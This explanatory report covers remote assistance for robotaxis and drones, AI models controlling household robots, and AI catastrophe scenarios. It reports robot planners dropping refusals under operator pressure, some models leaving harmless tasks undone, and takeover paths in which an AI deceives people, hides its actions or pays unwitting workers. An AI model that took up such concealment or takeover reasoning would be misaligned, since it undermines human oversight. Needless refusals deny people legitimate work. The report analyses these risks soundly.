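The doubling time is how long an error takes to double without correction. Suppose the controller's estimate places the robot's lean within a one-degree range. After one doubling time, the range is two degrees. One bit, indicating the left or right half of the range, brings it back to one degree. If fewer than one bit arrives per doubling time on average, the range keeps growing and the robot eventually falls, however well the controller is designed. If errors double every 0.1 seconds, at least 10 bits per second must get through.

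The doubling time is longer for taller machines. For a weight balanced on a light rod, it is about 0.1 seconds if the weight is 20 cm above the pivot and 0.22 seconds if it is one metre above. The taller machine needs only 4.5 bits per second, for the same reason that a broom is easier than a pencil to balance on a palm.

Video links carry millions of bits per second, so capacity is rarely the obstacle. Delay is the bigger problem, because an error keeps growing until the correction arrives:

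growth of an error = 2^(delay / doubling time)

If a robot's balance error doubles every 0.1 seconds and signals take half a second to travel to the operator and back, the error grows 32-fold before any correction takes effect. The operator's reaction time adds further delay. If the link drops for one second, the error grows 1,024-fold, which turns a millimetre into a metre. Designers therefore have a computer inside the robot control its balance.

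The machine itself also has to avoid collisions, because its stopping distance grows with every moment of delay. A distant person can help with decisions that will still be right several seconds later, such as how to get around a closed road. The NTSB's account of another Waymo crash shows this division of work. A car travelling at 17 mph braked by itself but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. An agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

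### When the link fails

Most of the companies told Markey that a car that loses its connection will pull over or otherwise reach a safe state by itself. Markey's office takes this as an admission that the cars depend on people, while the companies take it as proof that the cars don't. Both have a point, since a car may be able to stop safely without help but still need help to finish its journey. The companies' position is weak in assuming that the car will have a suitable place to stop. In San Francisco the link was working but slow, and some cars waited in the middle of traffic.

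An enemy may deliberately jam the radio link between a military drone and its pilot, as both armies do to small attack drones in Ukraine. Landing or flying home is a safe response to a lost link, but it also lets the jammer stop the attack. Makers have therefore added software that locks onto a target the pilot has picked and steers the drone for the rest of the flight without a signal.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. At those rates, a hit takes one or two drones instead of five to ten. The size of the improvement is much less certain than its direction, because these are wartime estimates that nobody has checked in controlled trials, and developers and military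 units have reasons to report success. Jamming and guidance may also have changed in the well over a year since the estimate.

Drone makers have responded to jamming by having software take over when the pilot loses the link. The pilot still chooses the target but cannot call off the attack once the link is gone, for example if a civilian walks into view. In the terms used for autonomous weapons, a human is in the loop when the target is selected but not at the end of the attack. Both armies also use drones that unreel a thin optical fibre behind them, which radio jamming cannot affect. The fibre keeps the pilot in control until impact, though it limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

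### Rules on remote operators

Markey's office reported in March 2026 that it had found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States. Missy Cummings of George Mason University had argued after the San Francisco power cut that governments need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

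California went further on 28 April 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted what the California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) calls the most significant update to its autonomous vehicle rules since 2018. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilised, which would give the public some of the information that the companies withheld from Markey.

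Two of the requirements set time limits. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. They must also direct their fleets to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official order, according to The Robot Report. The second rule should be easier to meet in a crisis, because one message can reach every car at once, whereas each call needs a free person to answer it. However, a car boxed in by traffic cannot leave the area even if it receives the message.

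China long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, but has since loosened the rule. If each intervention takes 30 seconds, cars under such a rule need to run unaided for only one minute between interventions. A fleet of 3,000 would have 1,000 operators on duty, enough to answer 300 simultaneous requests immediately. That is about 14 times Waymo's staffing in February, and most of the operators would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. A limit on how long cars may wait for help would address the same danger more directly and let companies choose between hiring people and improving their cars.

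Germany regulates remote supervision and remote driving separately. A 2021 law requires a driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, who can approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes and switch off its automatic driving. Since December 2025, a regulation has allowed remote driving on public roads in approved areas.

None of these rules helps much when a car does not detect that it needs advice. Waymo's agents respond to requests and do not watch the cars continuously, so a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may never send a request. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides in May over similar incidents and resumed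 them in July.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways starting 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars still make more than half a million trips a week on other streets. The ban will last until Waymo gives the DMV enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

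## Robots run by general-purpose AI models

Waymo can test its cars on a single job over millions of miles, but a household robot would have to do hundreds of jobs in rooms its maker has never seen. Developers are trying to build such robots around general-purpose AI models that take instructions in ordinary language. The person giving the instruction needs no technical skill but makes far fewer of the decisions.

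### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in images and text and outputs motor commands. Developers usually make one by taking a vision-language model, which has the same inputs but outputs text, and training it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. Some VLAs produce one command at a time, while others produce a short sequence of movements before taking in new images.

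Many humanoids divide the work into three layers (Huh, Gu and colleagues, *HomeBody*, 2026). A vision-language model interprets the scene and plans the next step, a vision-language-action (VLA) model turns that step into commands, and a controller coordinates the joints and keeps the robot upright. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026) gives figures for Helix, a system from the American company Figure. Helix's planning model has 7 billion parameters and runs seven to nine times a second. A network about a ninetieth of that size sends commands for 35 separate joint movements 200 times a second.

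The planning model is too slow to keep a robot balanced. If a balance error doubles every 0.1 seconds, as in the earlier example, it grows 2.4-fold between updates of a model that runs eight times a second, but by less than 4 percent between commands sent 200 times a second. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company trained the bottom layer of a later version entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 parallel environments.

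How the layers communicate affects what people can check. In Figure's *Helix*, the planning model passes its conclusions down as "latent semantic representations", which are lists of numbers that a person can't read. Google DeepMind's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, instead calls a VLA as a tool, much as a program calls a function (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). An investigator can use a log of those calls to see which steps the planner chose, but not why the VLA moved the arm as it did.

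A conventional industrial arm is much easier to inspect than a robot run by a vision-language-action (VLA) model. A programmer sets the arm's every position, speed and pause, and can run the whole sequence before anyone relies on it. If a part lies five centimetres from its usual place, the arm misses it, because nobody wrote an instruction for that case. A robot run by a VLA may cope with the misplaced part, but no line in its program specifies how to grip it. Most robots in use are still single-purpose machines like the conventional arm, according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026).

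### Who decides how to make the bed

Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident tells a humanoid robot to make the bed. The next table compares the choices involved in that task with those in a factory robot arm's routine.

| Choice | Factory arm | Bed-making robot |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as finished | The programmer sets the final position | The planner judges from camera images |
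| Route | The programmer sets each point | The models find a way around the furniture |
| Grip | The programmer picks the tool and the angle | The VLA picks a spot on the duvet, and one hand or two |
| Speed and force | The programmer sets both | The VLA chooses within the maker's limits |
| An object in the way | The arm hits it or stops | The planner moves it, works around it or asks |

At Helix's rate, a robot that spends five minutes making a bed issues 2.1 million joint commands (35 × 200 × 300) in response to three words from the resident. Nobody would want to make most of those choices, but a few matter a great deal, such as how to handle a lump under the duvet that may be a cat, or where to put a pair of glasses lying on the pillow.

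Some of the influence over what a robot does shifts to people who have never seen the room it works in. Figure trained the first version of its Helix model on about 500 hours of recordings of people steering robots remotely. If those people usually picked up cloth by its corners, the robot will probably do so too. The robot's maker also chooses which recordings to use and how hard the robot's hands may squeeze.

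The planner is still unreliable at detecting when to stop. Hansen and Xu report a test in which Gemini Robotics ER 2 sorted video frames of a task into five levels of progress, from just begun to nearly done. It was right 57.4 percent of the time, against 20 percent for random guessing. It was better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, which it did with 91.3 percent accuracy.

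### What plain language gives back

The resident could not have programmed an industrial arm. With a robot that understands speech, they can say "leave the glasses on the bedside table" and regain the choice of where the glasses go. They can also change their mind partway through the task. Huh and colleagues had a general model, GPT Astra, direct a humanoid in a kitchen it had not seen before. When someone told it, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?", the medicine was out of view, so the system searched images it had stored while exploring the room.

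Each sentence a person adds to an instruction settles one choice, but only if the person thinks of that choice. The facility managers had the same difficulty when they had to list unacceptable conditions for a cooling program. A robot can help by asking when an instruction is unclear, but current models rarely do. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues tested models on 6,069 instructions that a robot should question or decline, each paired with a real image. Some were impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. The best model responded correctly to 39 percent of the 6,069 instructions. When an instruction could refer to several objects, such as "the wooden block" in a scene with more than one, the models usually picked one, and none held back more than 6 percent of the time.

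Better prompts raised one robot planner's overall score from 16.5 to 93.6 percent. But every instruction in the test set called for a question or a refusal, so a robot that questioned everything would score 100 percent. The score doesn't measure whether the planner would needlessly question ordinary instructions.

Speech is a poor way to stop a robot in an emergency because the robot keeps moving while it interprets the command. In an Anthropic experiment with robot dogs, one team told its robot to go forward at one metre per second for five seconds, without noticing that another team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser caught the robot and switched it off by hand. According to *Knowing Their Limits*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, switching off a humanoid would make it fall, and the usual alternative, having it stand with its arms down, can also be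 risky if it is holding something.

### Success in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) names generalisation as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity, because every home has different objects in different places. Figure tested generalisation in 30 homes that were new to its robot, according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), which cites the company's September announcement. Figure compared two versions of its newest model that were identical except that one had first learned from videos of people. That version succeeded in 56 percent of attempts, and the other in 9 percent. An attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

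This is a large improvement, and the rule about interventions makes the result more informative than most companies' claims. However, Figure designed and scored the test itself and had trained the robot on the tasks beforehand, so only the homes were new. A success rate of 56 percent is far below what a household needs. If successes are independent, the robot would finish all of three chores about 18 percent of the time.

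### A general model programs a robot dog

The runaway robot was part of Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), which measured how much a general model helps people who know little about robots. The company randomly split eight of its researchers into two teams and asked each team to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. The team allowed to use Anthropic's model Claude completed seven of eight tasks, while the other team completed six. The Claude team also took about half as long on the tasks that both finished. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and the robot's sensors. The other team still had not connected by lunch and needed a hint from the organisers.

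One member of the team using Claude also built a controller that accepted ordinary sentences, so anyone could tell the robot to walk backward or do push-ups. The team's ball detector worked less well, because the team had trained it to recognise green balls and the organisers then put the ball on green artificial grass.

Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave most of the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the times were:

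| Who did the work | Total time |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | under 10 minutes |

A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. A human was therefore in the loop throughout, but a person who approves in ten minutes work that took a team six hours is unlikely to have examined it as closely as the team did.

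The model still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball toward the starting point, but with too little control. People using the manufacturer's handheld controller had fetched the ball after some practice, by watching where it went and correcting each push. The robot's built-in walking software kept it balanced, so the model never had to. Two teams of four are too few for a precise comparison, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but a gap this wide is hard to explain by chance. General-purpose models have become very good at the software side of robotics, but delicate physical correction remains difficult for them.

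### Recognising a danger and acting on it

Models are good at recognising dangers described in words, but they often break a robot's physical limits when choosing objects in images. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested models on 319 short scenarios based on American hospital injury reports. Asked which injury was most likely, three leading models of the time averaged 92.3 percent. The study also covered 164 images, shown with a physical limit on the robot, such as a maximum load of 20 kg. When models were asked to point to suitable objects, between 38.6 and 75 percent of their answers broke the limit, depending on the model.

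Tests from November 2026 had newer models control simulated robots. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 91 household scenes in which an ordinary instruction would cause harm, such as "close the microwave" while a cat is blocking the door. The right response was always to decline. They asked each model whether the instruction was risky, and separately had it control a robot arm given the same instruction. The table gives percentages for five of the twelve general-purpose models.

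| Model | Calls the instruction risky | Refuses when in control | Causes harm when in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9 | 72.2 | 23.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0 | 56.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6 | 12.8 | 63.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.8 | 0.0 | 16.5 |

In the remaining cases, the robot failed at the task without doing harm, which is why Gemma looks fairly safe despite never refusing. In about half of the harmful cases, the model never mentioned the danger or the victim while acting. Models did worst with poisons, for example when someone asked them to put a medicine bottle within a baby's reach. They refused only 6.7 percent of those instructions, perhaps because putting a bottle down looks harmless. A reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm across all twelve models from 37.4 to 30.4 percent.

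Chang and colleagues also tested eight VLAs, which almost never declined to act. A VLA outputs only movements, and the ones in this test had no refusals in their training data. They caused little harm mainly because they failed at most of the tasks. After further training on harmless examples of similar tasks, one VLA's harm rate rose from 19 to 34.6 percent. A more skilful VLA is therefore likely to be more dangerous unless another layer of the system, or a person, can refuse harmful instructions.

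Google DeepMind gives part of this job to the planner. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is near and restarts it once the area is clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) also announces a test of whether a planner refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when uncertain. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a robot still needs a separate protective stop.

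*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on the same eleven hazards to find where safe answers turn into unsafe actions. The six settings ranged from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. The share of unsafe actions rose from 14 percent in chat to 47 percent in the simulator. The whole increase came from three models whose weights anyone can download. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2 to 80 percent. The three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable increase.

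GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 39 percent of Chang and colleagues' cases but acted unsafely in at most 10 percent of Alt's. The difference may be partly due to the robots. Alt's models used ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour", whereas Chang and colleagues' models had to choose where to aim the gripper. Astra sometimes identified a danger and tried but failed to avoid it, as when it planned to keep the microwave door clear of the cat but hit the cat anyway. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model's safety score on one robot and set of controls applies to another.

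Alt also tested whether models that declined a request would comply if the operator insisted. A scripted operator offered reassurance, then claimed authority, then repeated the request. The models complied in 10 percent of these cases in chat and 22 percent when controlling a robot, mostly after the first reassurance. DeepSeek's model found that a sample contained *Salmonella*, declined to put it in a fridge meant for reagents, and then wrote in its reasoning, "Operator overrides. Put item 6 in fridge." OpenAI's two models never reversed a refusal, but they also left 20 and 28 percent of harmless tasks undone when controlling the robot.

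A more obedient robot gives the operator more control but does less to protect the colleague who opens the fridge. Alt suggests that an override should count only if the operator acknowledges the specific hazard. This seems right for hazards that affect other people, because it leaves the operator in charge while ensuring they know what they are deciding.

### Who is steering in a demonstration

Videos of humanoids doing housework often don't show whether a person is controlling the robot. In January 2024, viewers of a Tesla video of a robot folding a shirt noticed a gloved human hand at the edge of the picture, making the same movements as the robot. *Media Monitor* (2026) describes a more recent video in which the Chinese company Unitree showed its H2-X humanoid fighting off an intruder and lifting a car off a trapped person, without showing whether an operator was in control. In October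 2026, Token Runner checked all but one of a set of ten videos from six makers. In three of them, all from Figure, the company stated that the robot was autonomous. One other video had partial labels, and five had none.

A missing label doesn't prove that a person was steering the robot. But if someone was, viewers who assume the robot acted on its own credit it with the operator's eyesight and judgement, including every choice in the bed-making table. They may then expect a robot at home to notice the cat because the robot in the video seemed to.

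The American company 1X has been more open than most about its use of remote human operators. When the Wall Street Journal tested its home robot, NEO, in 2025, a voice said, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." The company's launch video labeled its autonomous scenes, which chief executive Bernt Børnich described as "100% autonomous." He also wrote that 1X hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026. According to the company's website, NEO normally works by itself, but owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through chores it doesn't know.

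Makers have a good reason to use remote operators, because each session produces recordings that can train the next model. But a stranger may then be looking around the owner's bedroom and choosing how to handle what is there. The owner needs to know when this is happening, who is responsible if something breaks, and what the robot will do if the connection fails.

Correctly labeling a robot video "autonomous" tells viewers little about the robot's reliability. A robot that succeeds 56 percent of the time needs fewer than two attempts on average to produce a flawless video, and one that succeeds 9 percent of the time needs about eleven. Viewers could judge reliability better if they knew the number of attempts.

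### When household robots might arrive

Companies with robots to sell give the most optimistic dates. *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut* (Poultney, 2026) reports that the co-president of Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker, expects its humanoid to be in homes within one to two years. *Media Monitor* reports that the startup Tuesday Labs is taking $200 deposits on a $20,000 home robot for 2028 or later, though the design still needs major changes.

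Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, expects robots in daily life within 5 to 10 years. Three years ago, Tan's answer would have been "probably not in my lifetime", and two years ago it would have been perhaps 10 years. The forecast relies on the pace of recent progress, and Project Fetch provides evidence that this pace has been fast. In August 2025, Claude working alone could not connect to a robot dog. By June 2026, it could connect and finish most of the other programming within minutes.

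Those who doubt humanoid robots rely more on what robots can do now. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin said that functioning humanoids do not yet exist and that a humanoid is rarely the right machine for a job. A wheeled robot has a stable base, so its software can plan mainly where to put things, while a humanoid's software must also manage forces and momentum. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol would prefer many specialised robots that cooperate. Neither denies that humanoids are improving, and Biswas said they had improved sharply at RoboCup, an international robot football competition, where they now fall less often and play without people following them around.

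Reliability is the strongest reason for doubt. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99 percent of them right will make 100 mistakes a day. To make only one mistake a week, it would need to get 99.9986 percent right. Most mistakes in making a bed are harmless, so people could tolerate more of them at home than in a hospital, but the robot would still have to avoid the few that injure someone.

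The forecasts also differ in what they count as success. A robot that does a few chores slowly and calls a remote operator for the rest could be in some homes within the one to two years Xpeng forecasts. A robot that can follow any reasonable instruction in any home without a human on standby is a much harder goal, and Figure's 56 percent suggests it is still some way off. Buyers of the first kind of robot will share control of its decisions with a company's staff.

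## Whether an AI needs machines in the physical world to cause a catastrophe

People still repair power stations and do nearly all the other physical work that keeps AI systems running. A robot that succeeds at 56 percent of household chores is not ready to take over those repairs. Some writers conclude from this that an AI could not destroy humanity without also destroying itself.

### The argument from physical dependence

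An AI runs on chips, which need electricity and cooling, and all this equipment wears out. A commentary in Fortune (2026) lists electricians, utility crews and construction labourers among the people whose constant work keeps data centres and power grids running. Miners and factory workers supply the spare parts. Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people (*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with the technology writer Timothy B. Lee). If those people died, the power would fail and the AI would stop. An AI with long-term goals therefore has a strong reason to keep people alive, at least until it can do without them.

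AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that dependence on people gives an AI no reason for restraint if it has no long-term goals, although such an AI would also have less reason to seek power. It adds that some people kill others and then themselves, so an intelligent agent may choose an outcome that it does not survive. Even when dependence gives an AI a motive for restraint, it doesn't reduce the harm the AI is able to do. It also doesn't protect against mistakes, because a program can malfunction regardless of what will happen to it afterwards.

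### RAND's four requirements

In 2025, a team at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for any AI to eliminate. It examined only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether one would try, and it did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

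The team considered nuclear war, disease and climate change. It concluded that even a war using every existing nuclear warhead would probably leave survivors. The Sociable, a technology news site, quotes the report as finding "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. The team thought deliberately caused pandemics or deliberate, extreme warming could cause extinction, but judged both immensely difficult and ruled out either happening by accident. Extinction is much harder to cause than mass death, because even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

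According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- an objective to do so
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people, because it would have to go on acting after society began to collapse

The team concluded that an AI without all four would fail. This is reasonable for an AI acting alone, but a group of people could supply the objective, and people the AI had deceived could operate the physical systems. The requirement to operate without people is also limited, because the AI would have to last only until the survivors were dead. That might take years, but the AI would not need to keep building new chips forever.

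Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, but opposes halting AI development because people value its likely benefits. Vermeer instead recommends work on AI safety and measures that would help against any cause of extinction, such as reducing the number of nuclear weapons and improving pandemic monitoring.

### Harm, disempowerment and survival

RAND used extinction as its threshold, so its findings are of little use for judging lesser catastrophes. Arguments about whether an AI needs a body often combine the claims that it could cause great harm, disempower humanity, and survive without humans. Disempowerment here means that people permanently lose any real influence over their future, even if they remain alive and well fed. An AI would need very different amounts of connection, sensing and mobility to do each of these three things.

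| Claim | Connection | Sensing | Mobility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing great harm | Helpful, but people can carry out a standalone machine's answers | Often none of its own, since people can describe the situation | None, if people or existing equipment act |
| Disempowering humanity | Extensive, throughout companies and governments | Mostly records that institutions already collect | Little, as long as people keep doing the physical work |
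| Surviving without humans | Throughout the supply chain for chips and power | Throughout mines, factories and power stations | A great deal, or some new technology that replaces it |

An AI can cause great harm without any machines of its own by giving a harmful answer that readers can't check or by helping someone with harmful aims. A network connection makes this harm happen faster and lets one fault affect many places at once.

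An AI would need more connectivity to disempower people, but not necessarily more robots. Cotra argued in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Kings depended on farmers for food and still ruled them. But farmers could sometimes win concessions by withholding their work, and people who maintain power stations would have the same kind of leverage if they could act together.

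Survival is the most demanding of the three. Cotra describes a "self-sufficient" AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair its power supply, mine raw materials, make new chips and handle unforeseen problems. To kill everyone and outlast them, AI systems would first need to become self-sufficient.

In a post quoted by *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the researcher David Dalrymple puts an irrecoverable loss of control 1 to 5 years away and human extinction 10 to 20 years away. These forecasts are one person's judgement, but they are consistent with each other, because people could lose control of AI well before any AI could do without people.

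### How software gets physical work done

The most direct reply to the argument that an AI needs machines in the physical world to cause a catastrophe is that software already operates much of that world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives this reply to the objection that "AI is just software". Software influences communications, financial markets, transport and industry, so its effects depend on which decisions it informs and which actions it enables. In response to the related objection that AI has no body, the paper argues that a robotic body is one of several channels of influence, which also include networks, organisations and human operators.

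A RAND exercise used a scenario in which an AI controls robots, drones, and the control systems for water and power. In a separate paper, RAND warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. It adds that robots will probably do more good than harm in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. Ruter's tests of electric buses in Norway illustrate both the danger and a way to reduce it, since the manufacturer could reach the buses' power supply remotely, but removing a SIM card cut off that access.

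These scenarios show what planners worry about, but they aren't evidence that an AI could take over a water supply. Many physical systems are also out of reach, including the equipment in about a third of the buildings Jung studied. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly caution that research on language models that use software tools demonstrates particular abilities under test conditions, but not reliable operation of critical infrastructure.

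People can carry out physical tasks for an AI that has no machines to do them. Experiments have shown that AI can persuade people to take small political actions, and an AI agent with a payment card can hire a plumber. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any person) coaching unskilled workers by phone as they build things. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, but hopes and expects that people would not tolerate it.

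But the AI would not need to persuade most of those workers of anything unusual. An electrician who repairs a substation for wages does not ask what every customer uses the power for. An AI that controlled a company's bank account and email could keep paying for electricity, repairs and new computers while these workers did their ordinary jobs. They would have to discover that something was wrong before they could decide to stop.

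Even then, stopping an AI may cause harm, because people also depend on it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a shutdown works well when people can detect the danger in time, find the machines responsible and stop them without creating a greater hazard. If hospitals, banks and supply chains rely on an AI, its owners may have the legal authority and physical access to switch it off, but no workable way to manage without it. Switching off one copy may also leave others running, and it can't undo anything people have already done on the AI's advice. People can preserve their control over the AI by keeping independent backup systems and staff who still know how to work without it.

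### Evidence for one step and for the whole path

Each reply describes a mechanism that already exists to some degree. In an October 2026 failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating evidence for single mechanisms as evidence for a complete path to catastrophe. Researchers have observed that AI systems can use tools and that failures can spread through connected infrastructure. Anyone arguing that this could lead to extinction must also explain why the harm would keep spreading, why safeguards would fail and why the survivors could never recover.

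For example, if a path has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, the whole path has about a 3 percent chance. If an experiment proves that the first step is certain, the chance rises to only about 6 percent. This reasoning can also make a danger look too small. Almost any event seems unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps, and one failure, such as a loss of communications, may make several later steps more likely. There may also be other paths to the same result.

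The analysis covers three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and the disempowerment of humanity. It calls these existential outcomes and divides their total probability in two:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that people avoid all three outcomes even though AI has contributed to a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance, Q is 95 percent, and the chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe is 2 percent. The total chance of an existential outcome is then 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 percent. Halving the chance of catastrophe would lower this total only to 2.25 percent, because most of the risk in this example comes from gradual disempowerment.

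Sienicki and Sienicki give no real values for these quantities, and they say their analysis does not follow the standard engineering procedure of scoring how likely and how detectable each failure is. The analysis therefore can't establish how dangerous AI is. They suggest measuring narrower things, such as how often monitors detect a specified dangerous behaviour while there is still time to respond, and how often people then stop it.

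The distinction between mechanisms and paths is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of extinction, but a much weaker reason to feel reassured. Nobody can run an experiment in which humanity dies out, so there will be no direct evidence for the last step whether the danger is large or small.

### Losing influence gradually

Humanity could also lose control without any AI seizing it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event usually caused by a superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions such as manipulation, security breaches, surveillance and economic upheaval gradually weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

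Under the accumulative hypothesis, the final shock may be fairly ordinary. Suppose a society can withstand any crisis less severe than one that strikes once a century on average. Its chance of being overwhelmed within 20 years is about 18 percent. If years of smaller harms weaken it until a once-a-decade crisis could overwhelm it, the chance rises to 88 percent, even though the crises are no worse than before.

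In 2025, Jan Kulveit and co-authors proposed a different gradual route, which they call gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how it would work. AI replaces people's labour and then their role in economic decisions. AI-generated content increasingly shapes culture and may exploit people's weaknesses. Governments come to rely on AI for administration and no longer need citizens to take part. Each institution keeps working, perhaps better than before, but slowly stops serving human interests, and people can no longer change its direction.

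The political part of this argument depends on what governments need from their citizens. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that states have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given people power over their rulers. Rulers funded by oil revenue can already ignore the public, and Binder warns that full automation could put every state in that position.

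The gradual route to catastrophe needs many network connections but few robots at first, because offices can hand decisions to AI without them. Robots matter later because people who drive lorries and repair power lines can stop working, so governments and companies have to take some account of what they want. Machines that could do all the physical work would remove this source of influence too.

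Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such scenarios leave out how people would respond. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. The scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and provoke countermovements. Different countries would also adopt AI at different speeds, and some might reverse course.

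This is a fair objection to any claim that the slide is inevitable, but it's weaker against the claim that the slide is possible, because opponents need some means of forcing a change. Strikes work when employers need the strikers, so people who object early have better prospects than people who wait until machines can replace them. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, and argues that the most serious disruptions may come from this reaction as well as from the technology itself.

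### How many robots there are

The claim that AI could survive without people depends most on robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that the number of industrial robots in operation rose by 9 percent in 2025. A later IFR release (2026) counts shipments of professional service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates production of humanoids and other robots. Recalls give a recent figure for the number of Waymo's driverless cars, but not for other companies' fleets.

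| Machines | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million | In operation in 2025 |
| Industrial robots | Over 600,000 | Installed during 2025 |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 | Shipped during 2025 |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | Produced in 2025 |
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | Produced in 2025 |
| Waymo driverless cars | 4,488 | Recalled in November 2026 |

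Denain and Rivière also count about 33 million wheeled robots, most of which are robot vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. Machines that can move are common, but few can do much with the objects they reach. Most industrial robots can handle heavy parts precisely but stay in one place. Humanoids are meant to both move around and handle objects. Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people, and manufacturers produced fewer than one humanoid for every thousand of them.

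The robots are also concentrated in China. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the country installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59 percent of the world total. IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029. At 7 percent a year, annual installations would take about ten years to double.

### How fast robots could multiply

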